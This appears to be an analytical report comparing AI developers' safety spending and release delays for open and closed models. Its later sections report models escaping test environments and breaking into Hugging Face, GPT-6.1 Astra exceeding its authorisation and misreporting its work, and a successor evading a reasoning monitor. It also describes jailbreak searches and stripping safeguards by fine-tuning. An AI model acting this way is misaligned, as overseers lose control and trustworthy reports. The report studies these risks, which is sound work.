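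Short documents don't prove that Meta did little testing. It had already built its biology and cyber tests for the hosted versions, so it could rerun them cheaply and had less need to explain the methods again. But the missing report would be unusually useful for judging what the company spent, because under the April framework these reports are supposed to include details of the "time and resources spent" on evaluations. That is closer to a safety budget for one model than anything else Meta has promised.

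### Did Meta test for tampering?

The launch post mentions no attempt to retrain the model for harmful purposes. Meta describes the added training as protection against misuse of the model as released, which is a different problem from misuse of an altered model. The full report may describe a tampering test, but there is reason to think Meta already knew roughly what the result would be.

For the July report, Meta prepared a "helpful-only" variant of Muse Spark 1.1 that was not trained to refuse requests. This variant shows what an attacker could get by removing the model's refusals, but not what they could gain by training it further on biology. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that removing refusals accounts for most of the danger.

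Meta kept its high risk rating for chemical and biological weapons when it assessed the unprotected Muse Spark 1.1, and it could no longer rule out a high rating for cyberattacks. The model solved 93% of the hacking exercises on Cybench, a standard test, up from 65% in April. It would probably have failed the standard that OpenAI set for gpt-oss, although the two companies define high risk differently.

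Muse Spark Open is a later version of that model, and Meta says it met the company's thresholds for release. Meta may have counted the added safety training as a sufficient safeguard, but that would be hard to defend because in May outsiders removed the safeguards from its own Llama 3.3 within minutes. Alternatively, the new framework may set different thresholds or make more allowance for models that are already public. Or version 1.2 may be weaker than its predecessor at biology and hacking, though that would be surprising in a model built for programming. Only the first explanation depends on the extra safety work having achieved much.

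### What the 71 days can show

Meta surely spent some of the time between the hosted launch and the open release on safety work, but it also finished several other things by 15 October.

Meta released Muse Glimmer under an existing licence but wrote a new one for Muse Spark Open. Lambert reports that products must display the words "Built with Muse", and that companies with revenue of more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement to deploy the model. Seven companies offered the model on their servers on the first day, and four services offered the weights for download. Arrangements with that many partners take time.

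Meta also optimised the model for chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia, and tested it on the pair of Apple computers by having it fix an iPhone app and edit video. Its engineers rewrote some of the model's basic operations to run up to four times faster on Nvidia hardware.

Competition may have determined the exact date Meta released the weights. Two Western rivals, Reflection and Mistral, had just announced the scores of their own open models, and Lambert notes that Meta released the weights of a stronger model before either of them did. Three days before the release, Meta had launched Muse Wonder, a closed model better than Muse Spark. Meta had also kept the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 closed for slightly longer than the two-month lead that Zuckerberg values highly.

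The missing report is the best clue to which task took longest, and it suggests that Meta was not waiting mainly for safety work. On 15 October the licence, the hosting partners and the Apple version were ready, but the full account of the safety evaluation was not. It probably would have been if safety work had been the main delay. This evidence is weak, because writing up tests takes longer than running them. Meta also missed its own estimate of a few weeks, and a bad test result could have been the cause.

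Even if safety work took the whole period, we couldn't tell from the period's length how much it cost. At an assumed $1 million a year for each person, a team of 20 working for all 71 days would cost about $3.9 million, while two people working for two weeks would cost $77,000. Meta also briefly held back a closed model, Muse Spark 1.3 Max, so it does not delay only open releases.

Whatever its cause, the wait let Meta watch people use version 1.2 for ten weeks before giving up control of it. Moonshot allowed itself eleven days with Kimi K3. Hosted use can reveal faults that ordinary users run into and jailbreaks that they share, but it reveals little about what someone could do after removing the model's refusals.

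### What changed between April and August?

Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private in April, but by 10 August it was promising to release the weights of a later version. It does not seem to have explained why it would release one and not the other.

The unmodified model had become harder to misuse. Besides the fall in jailbreaks, version 1.1's rate of harmful behaviour fell from 48% to 1% on a test of whether a model will act against its operators to avoid being shut down or replaced. These improvements could explain why Meta opened the weights if it had kept the first version closed because of how it might behave in ordinary use. They don't explain the decision if the concern was tampering, because the model without its safeguards had become more dangerous over the same months.

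Other companies' releases are another possible explanation. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July, and Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August. Lambert ranks both above Muse Spark Open in general ability, so the marginal risk of opening Meta's model had probably fallen since April. However, general ability is an imperfect guide to ability in biology, and Meta's tests had shown in April that an open model was about level with Muse Spark on the most dangerous tasks.

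Meta's strategy had also changed. It promised to open Muse Spark on the same day as Zuckerberg's essay in favour of open models, and a company that campaigns for openness has an obvious reason to publish something better than a small distilled model. All of these explanations could be partly true. But only the first involves Meta doing any safety work, and it had done most of that work for the hosted versions, which makes its safety spending hard to infer.

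### Keeping Muse Wonder closed

Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, launched on 12 October, as the company's most capable models. Lambert places them behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional tests and about level with the best from OpenAI and Google. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta intends to keep Muse Wonder proprietary and that Wang gave security and performance as the reasons.

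Security presumably refers to the risk of misuse, but performance could mean that the model is too powerful to publish safely, that it works best on Meta's own systems, or that it is too good to give to competitors. The last would be a commercial reason. Meta has kept its strongest model closed at every stage since April, but it would do so whether its motive was commercial or cautious.

Withholding a model's weights can replace some safety spending. Take the simple model of the safety budget, with its invented figures. Suppose a serious flaw would cost the developer $500 million if it published the weights, and safeguards are so easy to strip that halving the risk costs $39 million. The best safety budget is then about $55 million, which still leaves an 11% chance that a flaw ships, and the total expected cost is $111 million. If the developer keeps the model on its servers, a flaw costs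 $50 million and halving the risk costs only $3.5 million. The best budget falls to $5.5 million and the total expected cost to about $10.5 million. On these figures, the developer should publish only if openness is worth at least $100 million to it.

Suppose the developer waits until rivals have published similar models, so that nine-tenths of the harm would happen anyway. If it counts only the harm it adds, both losses fall to a tenth. The best safety budget is then zero in both cases, and publishing makes sense if it is worth more than $13.5 million. Waiting has turned a strong case against publishing into a fairly easy case for it, without any spending on safety. Meta's decisions on Muse Spark fit this pattern, although they don't prove the company reasoned this way.

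A closed model has its own costs, which offset part of the saving. Meta has to monitor Muse Wonder for as long as it sells access. A company also has to guard a model's weights until it publishes them. Meta's April framework requires tighter controls on who can access the weights of a high-risk model, to prevent theft or tampering.

Withholding a model also doesn't make it safer to publish later. If Meta wanted to rely on safeguards in a future version of Muse Wonder to justify opening it, it would need safeguards more robust than refusals, such as filtered training data, and would have to pay for them before the main training run. Keeping the current version closed removes the immediate need for this work, and Meta may never have a strong reason to do it if it expects to publish only after rivals have caught up.

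Comparing safety budgets within Meta is complicated because the company chooses which models to open partly by how dangerous they are, so the ones it publishes should need less safety work than the ones it keeps. If Muse Spark Open received less safety spending than Muse Wonder, that would not by itself be a sign of neglect. Meta's most effective protection against tampering with Muse Wonder was the decision not to publish it. The main thing Meta gave up by that decision was whatever it would have gained from openness, which no safety budget would include.

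## How much safety work do other developers report for their open models?

OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous before releasing it was unusual. Most developers of popular open models publish little about protecting them against tampering, even though a basic test of that protection is cheap. Google and Amazon develop both open and closed models, but their most detailed known tests of dangerous abilities were on closed ones. Weaker models need fewer tests, which explains some of the difference, but this no longer applies to the strongest open models, some of which match the closed flagships of a year earlier.

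### What ten popular model families report

Casper and colleagues surveyed what developers write about safeguards for their open models. They used download figures as of 15 October 2025 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Among organisations that had released a general-purpose language model that year, they took the ten with the most all-time downloads and picked each one's most popular model. They treated models that shared the same documentation as one family.

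They then searched each family's technical report or model card for five safeguards that matter especially for open weights:

- choosing training data for safety
- training that makes safeguards harder to remove
- testing what the model can do after tampering
- releasing the model in stages
- tracing copies of the model and the changes people make to them

They also noted how much each developer wrote.

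| Model family | Developer | Choosing data for safety | Tampering tests | The other three safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A section | No mention | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | A separate paper | No mention |
| Nemotron Nano | Nvidia | A paragraph | No mention | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph | No mention | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | No mention | No mention |
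| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | No mention | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| EXAONE Deep | LG | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.AI | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention | No mention |

Six of the ten developers mention choosing data for safety, but some of these mentions concern later stages of training, where filtering does less to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model than it does in the first stage. Only OpenAI reports tampering tests, and no developer mentions tamper-resistant training. Overall, the survey found something to record in seven of 50 possible entries, including two for gpt-oss.

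Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" doesn't mean a developer did no work. Developers may not use these safeguards, may use them without writing about them, or may be waiting for better methods. The survey measured only how much developers wrote about their safeguards, not whether the safeguards worked.

The survey by Casper and colleagues deliberately excludes a lot of ordinary safety work, including training a model to refuse harmful requests, testing an unaltered model for dangerous abilities, and publishing a separate filter model, as IBM and Nvidia do. Some of the safeguards it does count, such as tracing copies, would make little sense for a model that never leaves its developer's servers. The survey therefore can't show whether open models get less safety work than closed ones.

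Nine developers reported no tampering tests, probably for reasons other than cost. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack on a model's safeguards may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A study as thorough as OpenAI's would cost far more, but any of these organisations could afford a basic version. However, there is no standard procedure to follow, and a company gains little by announcing that its safeguards can be removed in minutes. Casper and colleagues also say that private developers have limited incentives to build robust safeguards for open models.

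The survey is also more than a year old, and at least one developer has since changed its practice. Z.AI's report on GLM-4.5 mentions none of the five safeguards, but in 2026 the company helped write a risk framework for open models and released GLM-5.3 in stages.

### Google's Gemma and Gemini

Google's reports on dangerous abilities in its open Gemma models have become thinner as the models have improved.

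In 2024 Google tested Gemma 2 for hacking, persuasion, self-replication and knowledge useful for weapons, and published the results. For Gemma 3, released in March 2025, it used a "streamlined" set of tests. Google wrote in the Gemma 3 technical report that thoroughly testing a more capable model often gives enough assurance about less capable ones. It still gave Gemma 3 multiple-choice tests on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear dangers, because the model was better at science than its predecessors, and found that it knew little about those dangers.

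Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026, according to *Gemma 4* (2026), a review of the model's documents by the Irish research group AIAL. In the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google writes that the model undergoes "the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". The tests it describes cover content that breaks Google's rules, such as hate speech, harassment, sexual material and encouragement of suicide. Google ran them without safety filters, which is the right choice because people will run the model without them. Google reports "minimal policy violations" but gives no figures. The report contains no results on weapons or hacking and names no outside testers.

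Google has published much more about the closed models of the same period. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), it promised a fuller technical report once the Gemini 2.5 models were generally available. That report came out in June 2025 and included tests for weapons, hacking, AI research and deceptive behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well enough at hacking to set off an early warning, although Google judged that it fell short of the critical level. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published a separate report on severe risks. Its researchers modelled how much extra harm attackers could do with the model's help and whether it could make major cyberattacks cheaper.

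| | Gemma 3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | March 2025, open | March 2025, closed | April 2026, open | November 2025, closed |
| Harmful content tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous ability tests | Weapons knowledge | Weapons, hacking, AI research, deception | No results in the technical report | A separate report |
| Outside testers | None named | Yes, unnamed | None named | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and others |
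| Google's framework for severe risks | Google says it upheld its commitments | Results for each threshold | Google says it upheld its commitments | Results for each threshold |

The framework in the last row sets levels of ability at which a model could pose severe risks without further protection. Google DeepMind describes it as a system for its "most powerful foundation models", which it calls frontier models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) was in force when Gemma 4 came out, but the Gemma 4 report cites only the 2024 original. Google could keep every commitment in the framework without testing Gemma 4 for weapons or hacking if it judged the model well below the frontier. It may instead have run those tests and not published them, as the claim about "the same" evaluations suggests.

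Even the same tests as Gemini's would not be enough for Gemma 4, because its users can retrain it. Google reports no test of what a retrained version could do.

Google acknowledged in its Gemma 3 report that publishing weights is irreversible and therefore requires rigorous risk assessment. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* doesn't mention irreversibility. It states that Google shares models only when "confident that the benefits significantly outweigh foreseeable risks" and remains committed to monitoring how people use them, although Google can't monitor downloaded copies.

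The lack of named outside testers matters less for an open model in one respect, because anyone can test it after release. Outsiders need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model, and the arrangements can be elaborate. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how Google and AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, tested the closed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside a protected computing environment. This let Google keep its weights secret and MLCommons, an industry group, keep its test questions secret. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had processed them before. The test was a demonstration of the method rather than a check before launch. Outsiders can test Gemma without such an arrangement, but whatever they find after its release comes too late to keep the weights private.

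### Amazon's Ergo and Nova

Amazon's closed models, called Nova, have a published record of safety tests. They are less central to Amazon's business than GPT models are to OpenAI's, since Amazon also sells access to other companies' models.

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* covers severe risks that appear as models grow larger and more capable. It sets a critical threshold in each of three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and automated AI research. If a model crosses a threshold, Amazon must add safeguards or pause the launch. Amazon says it must assess these risks before every release. METR gave Amazon feedback on the framework.

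Amazon applied the framework to Nova Premier, a large closed model it released in April 2025. It had outside specialists test chemical, biological and nuclear scenarios and concluded that the model was below the critical threshold for weapons, according to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It later evaluated Nova 2.0 Lite in the same three areas, using automated tests, expert red-teaming and studies of how much the model helped people. Amazon also describes manual, automated and third-party red-teaming of its frontier models in OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

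No equivalent account of Ergo seems to be available yet. This isn't evidence of neglect, because Amazon published its full evaluation of Nova Premier more than two months after releasing the model, and Ergo had been out for only four days by 5 December. Ergo's model card may also contain results. If Amazon follows its own rule about every release, it has already assessed Ergo in all three areas, and publishing the results could settle the question.

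Amazon's public statements on safety are general. In September it called for "rigorous testing" and safeguards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). A week before Ergo came out, Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, argued that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake", according to Moore's *'Get the foundation right'* (2026). Garman was discussing AI in general, but his remark applies especially well to open weights. Amazon presents giving up control of the weights as a benefit to customers in its launch announcement for Ergo, saying customers told it that open weights "put them in control of their AI".

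### Do weaker models need fewer tests?

A developer can reasonably test a weak model less than a strong one. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) looked at the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face and found that some were about 400 times larger than others. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but giving all ten the same tests would be wasteful. LLaDA-8B, a research model with 8 billion weights, probably didn't need a study of malicious fine-tuning, so its blank row in the survey is little cause for concern.

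Limited capability can't explain every gap in reporting, though. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released Llama 4, its most advanced open series at the time, without publishing an assessment of the models under its own safety framework.

Google's reasoning about Gemma 3 works only while the stronger model is safe without special protection. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100 on some test of weapons knowledge. This year's flagship scores 80 and the open model 50, so testing the flagship thoroughly is enough to clear both. Next year's flagship scores 150 and the open model 110. The open model is now further behind the flagship, but it is too dangerous to publish. The flagship may still be acceptable because of the monitoring and filters on its developer's servers, which the open model won't have.

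Google may be approaching that point. The table compares its models on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam has harder questions from many fields. The Gemini scores are from Google's launch announcements.

| Model | Release | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam, without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (open) | March 2025 | 42.4% | Not reported |
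| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | March 2025 | 84.0% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | November 2025 | 91.9% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | April 2026 | 84.3% | 19.5% |

When Gemma 4 came out, it was clearly weaker than the best Gemini model but about level with the Gemini model from a year earlier, which Google had tested for weapons and hacking capabilities. Google tested Gemma 3's knowledge of weapons because the model had improved at science. Gemma 4's science score is twice Gemma 3's, which gives Google a stronger reason to run such a test and publish the result.

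These scores don't prove that Gemma 4 is as dangerous as Gemini 2.5 Pro, because a small model can answer exam questions well and still fail at long, practical tasks such as breaking into a network. That is a reason to measure practical abilities directly rather than assume they are low.

Small models are also easier to misuse in that they need less computing power. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from the largest open models comes mostly from well-resourced attackers, because running and retraining such models takes so much computing power. The compressed version of Gemma 4 31B needs only about 20 gigabytes of memory, which a good gaming graphics card has. A slightly less capable model that many more attackers can use may need at least as much testing.

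A model's overall rank also may not reflect its ability in one dangerous field. Zhang notes that gpt-oss-120b scored within 1.2 percentage points of the closed o3 on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting in OpenAI's tampering tests.

The claim that Ergo is weak depends heavily on the comparison. Cornelißen (2026), in *Amazon Ergo*, reports that Ergo scored 38 on an independent index of ability, while the Chinese open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. In Amazon's own results, some of which come from independent leaderboards, the gap between Ergo and closed models varies from test to test.

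| Model | DeepSWE (programming) | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|
| Ergo (open) | 74.2 | 21.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 77.9 | 35.7 |
| Opus 5.5 (closed, current) | 71.3 | 61.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed, current) | 71.2 | 67.9 |
| Opus 4.8 (closed, previous) | 60.1 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed, previous) | 69.2 | 6.3 |

Ergo is far behind the current flagships at scientific work but more than twice as good as their predecessors. OpenAI already treated GPT-5, which is older than GPT-5.5, as potentially dangerous in biology. Amazon therefore could not justify skipping serious tests by saying Ergo is too weak to need them, though it could argue that Ergo adds little risk because Kimi is stronger and already public.

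The comparison with Nova supports the same conclusion. Amazon compared Ergo with twelve other models but none of its own, so there is no direct measurement. But Ergo beats GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on many tasks, so it is almost certainly stronger than Nova Premier, which dates from early 2025. Amazon also ran its three-part evaluation on Nova 2.0 Lite, even though it is a "Lite" model. By that standard, Ergo should get at least as much testing as either Nova model, even before considering that Amazon can't withdraw the weights once they are released.

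### Why resistance to misuse doesn't reveal the budget

Outsiders can measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, even when its developer doesn't report its safety work. In January 2025, researchers at the networking and security company Cisco and at the University of Pennsylvania tested models on 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts. They used an automated program to search for wordings that would get past each model's refusals.

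| Model | Weights | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 96% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 36% |
| o1-preview | Closed | 26% |

Both open models did worse than all four closed ones. But Llama, the more resistant open model, did worse than GPT-4o, the least resistant closed one, by only five requests out of 50, a difference small enough to be chance. The gap between OpenAI's two models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, was much larger, at 60 percentage points. GPT-4o was OpenAI's main product at the time, so lower safety spending alone surely doesn't explain that gap. o1-preview could reason about its rules before answering, which probably helped a great deal.

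Results among open models vary just as widely. In November 2025 Cisco published a test of eight of them, using simulated conversations in which the attacker kept trying over several turns. The attacks succeeded 26% of the time against Google's Gemma 3 1B and 93% of the time against Mistral Large 2, which has more than a hundred times as many weights. Google may well have put more effort into refusals than Mistral did. But part of a very small model's resistance may require no safety spending, because the model can't follow a complicated attack or give a useful answer.

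A developer's results don't always improve from one model to the next either. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) compares all four generations of Gemma using a program that evolves attacks. The program started with 400 HarmBench requests, then repeatedly altered and combined them, keeping a varied set of successful attacks. It ran three times against each generation, each time for 200 rounds of 50 attacks, or about 120,000 attacks in all. The researchers found that safety got worse with Gemma 3. They note that Gemma 3 was also the first generation to process images, so the change could be a side effect of the new design rather than of a smaller safety budget.

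This finding also makes Google's claims about Gemma 4 harder to interpret. Google reports that Gemma 4 improved on earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety and significantly outperformed Gemma 3 overall. If Gemma 3 was unusually weak, outperforming it is not much of an achievement, and without figures readers can't tell how large the improvement was.

The tests are cheap. The Gemma comparison took about 60 hours of chip time, or roughly $240 at an assumed $4 an hour, and the researchers at Cisco and Pennsylvania put the cost of theirs at under $50. A developer could run the same attacks before release and train its model to refuse them, which would improve its score without making the safeguards harder to remove. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss must have cost far more, and it did not improve the released model's resistance to jailbreaks.

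## Are closed flagships delayed for safety as well, and what do delays prove?

Developers have held back closed models for safety as well as open ones, sometimes giving up more to do so, so a delay to an open model doesn't by itself show that open models get special care. OpenAI said it delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests. In September 2026 it dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its next flagship, because the model had become worse at staying within its instructions and at reporting what it had done. A delay is fairly good evidence that a company was willing to wait, but it reveals little about how much the company spent on safety in the meantime.

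### The training pause before GPT-6 Astra

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta had also seen models escape from their test environments.

OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The pause affected part of the work on Astra, the flagship OpenAI was preparing to release, although Astra was not involved in the break-in. The company used the time to isolate its training computers, monitor them more closely and tighten its standards for the models' behaviour. It held back larger training runs for later versions of Astra until it had stricter security rules for them, and restarted the main one on 28 August.

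OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's release for several weeks because the model was so good at hacking. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI wanted better protection against criminals who might use the model and against the model taking unauthorised action.

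In OpenAI's published results, Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach off-limits systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. But OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which changed the first stage of its training, so much of the improvement came from work that began before the delay.

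GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

### Why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version in October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at working without human help. The model was meant for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

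On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would hold the model back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, which covered whether it kept to what it was authorised to do and how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

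Jain connected the problem to the model's greater persistence. This is plausible, because a model that has learned to finish tasks no matter what may treat a missing permission as another obstacle to get around. It may then leave the workaround out of its report, since reporting a clean success is likely to score better.

The training run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August may well have produced GPT-6.1 Astra, though OpenAI didn't name the version it was training. If it did, the stricter rules for training didn't prevent the regression, but stricter standards for behaviour may have helped OpenAI catch it.

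Some news outlets called the decision a cancellation and others a delay. GPT-6.1 Astra never came out, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. Customers therefore got a new flagship between two and a half and seven weeks later than planned, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 Astra would have launched.

OpenAI improved the model's performance in those weeks as well as fixing its behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra*. It also became better at making slides and spreadsheets.

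In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews OpenAI's account of its safety tests, which had mixed results. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most behavioural tests, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. This is worryingly similar to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, although OpenAI may have found the new fault milder. The "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) presumably covers it.

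GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of OpenAI, argues that unchanged scores are therefore a sign of losing ground. OpenAI did add what it calls its strongest safeguards yet, and tightened the model's refusals after finding that jailbreaks had become more effective. Still, someone who knew only about the seven-week delay would probably expect a clearer improvement.

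### Holding back part of a closed model

The developer of a closed model can often release only part of it, or release it to only some customers. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, for example, it limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

Anthropic had imposed a much broader restriction on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. It said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about a dozen large partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar.

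Anthropic also said it would test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before offering models like Mythos widely. This is a sensible way to learn about a safeguard that runs on the developer's own servers, but it would help little with an open model.

Unusually, Anthropic paired this restricted release with a promise of up to $100 million in free use of Mythos and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Neither figure is a safety budget for the model. The $100 million is the retail value of the free use, which would have cost Anthropic less to provide, and most of the benefit went to other companies' software. After using up their credits, participants could buy more at five times the price of Anthropic's Opus model, so the restriction didn't cut off all revenue.

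Other motives may have contributed. Mythos was expensive to run, and Anthropic might have struggled to serve it to millions of people. A model supposedly too dangerous to sell also attracts a lot of publicity. But restricted access has since become common. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now let only vetted users access the versions of their models that are best at hacking.

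Meta's delay to Muse Spark 1.3 was far smaller. *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), published on 2 September, announced that most of the model's reasoning modes were available that day. The "max" mode, for especially hard problems, would follow "shortly after we finish additional safety testing". The delay reportedly lasted two days. Meta didn't explain what it was testing, but the post confirms that the company held back part of a closed model to finish safety work.

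Partial releases make delays to closed models look shorter. If testers are worried about one ability, the developer of a closed model can withhold it and sell the rest. With an open model, a similar worry may force the developer to hold back the whole release. A longer delay for an open model can therefore reflect a lack of alternatives rather than greater care.

### GPT-2's nine months

OpenAI released GPT-2, an open model, in stages in 2019. When it announced the model on 14 February, it published only the smallest of four versions. GPT-2 could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text, and OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published the second version in May, the third in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

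OpenAI and its partners used the delay for research. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's articles. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly higher than the version already public, which scored 6.72. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that it could produce propaganda for four different ideologies. This was an early form of the malicious fine-tuning that OpenAI later did on gpt-oss. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised text from the largest version about 95% of the time, but didn't consider it good enough to use alone.

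By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that people were misusing the smaller versions. It could get this useful information only by releasing the model in steps. If it had found misuse, it could have withheld the next version, but it could not have recalled those already released.

The last 75 days of OpenAI's delay probably did little to reduce risk, because anyone who wanted a model of that size could already download a copy. Two researchers from Brown University had trained their own version of the largest model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and published it in August.

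Waiting also carried little commercial risk for OpenAI, which had no commercial products in 2019 and so no customers to lose. Some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and GPT-2 got far more coverage than language models usually did at the time. OpenAI described the staged release as an experiment in how to publish such research responsibly.

### Open and closed delays compared

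The table includes gpt-oss, Muse Spark Open and Anthropic's November 2026 decision to put off training its latest model. The explanations in the last column are plausible but not established.

| Model | Length of delay | Stated reason | Known safety work | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (open, 2019) | 264 days for the largest version | Fake news, impersonation and spam | Release in stages, outside studies of misuse, a detector | Publicity, an experiment in publishing |
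| gpt-oss (open, 2025) | About three weeks, after an earlier delay | More safety tests | New experiments after outside review | A strong rival model, a first delay for research |
| Muse Spark Open (open, 2026) | 71 days after the hosted launch | None for the wait | Additional safety training | Licence, hosting partners, work on different chips |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed, 2026) | Several weeks for parts of the work, including a two-week training pause | Hacking by users or by the model itself | Isolated training computers, stronger refusals, more monitoring | Damage to OpenAI's reputation after the Hugging Face break-in |
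| GPT-6.1 Astra (closed, 2026) | Never released, replaced after 50 days | Unauthorised actions and misleading reports | Tests that found the regression | A poor product for customers, a cheaper model ready to launch |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed, 2026) | No general release planned at launch | Ability to find and exploit software flaws | Access for defenders first, new safeguards on a weaker model | High running costs, publicity |
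| Muse Spark 1.3, max mode (closed, 2026) | Reportedly two days | Additional safety testing | Not described | Unfinished product work |
| Anthropic's latest model (closed, 2026) | At least six weeks before training | Meeting safety standards | Not comparable, since training had not begun | Scrutiny before its stock market listing |

The lengths of these delays aren't directly comparable. The 264 days for GPT-2 are counted from its announcement, while the 71 days for Muse Spark Open are counted from the launch of a hosted version, which people could use in the meantime. Only the gpt-oss and GPT-6.1 Astra delays can be measured against a planned release date, and those dates were approximate.

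### What the waiting cost

A delay's length is also a poor guide to its cost. If OpenAI's two-week training pause had left 100,000 chips idle, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour each, it would have wasted about $67 million. If OpenAI had given the chips to other projects instead, the pause might have cost almost nothing. Even the $67 million wouldn't have been safety spending, since idle chips don't make a model safer.

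Some safety spending causes no delay. OpenAI runs classifiers that check GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions while people use it, and pays for them for as long as the model is in service.

Delays are more useful as evidence of what a company is prepared to give up. The economist Michael Spence explained the principle in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). A degree can show employers that someone is able, even if the person learned nothing useful, provided that less able people would not have found it worth the money and effort. Similarly, a delay is convincing evidence that a company cares about safety if a company that didn't care would have found it too expensive to imitate.

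Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised OpenAI's revenue of about $109 million a day by 2%. Holding it back from mid-October until 17 November would then have cost about $72 million in sales. If gpt-oss was worth $20 million a year to OpenAI in indirect benefits, a three-week delay would have cost about $1.2 million. A company that valued the good publicity from a safety delay at $10 million would have delayed gpt-oss for the publicity alone, but not GPT-6.1 Astra.

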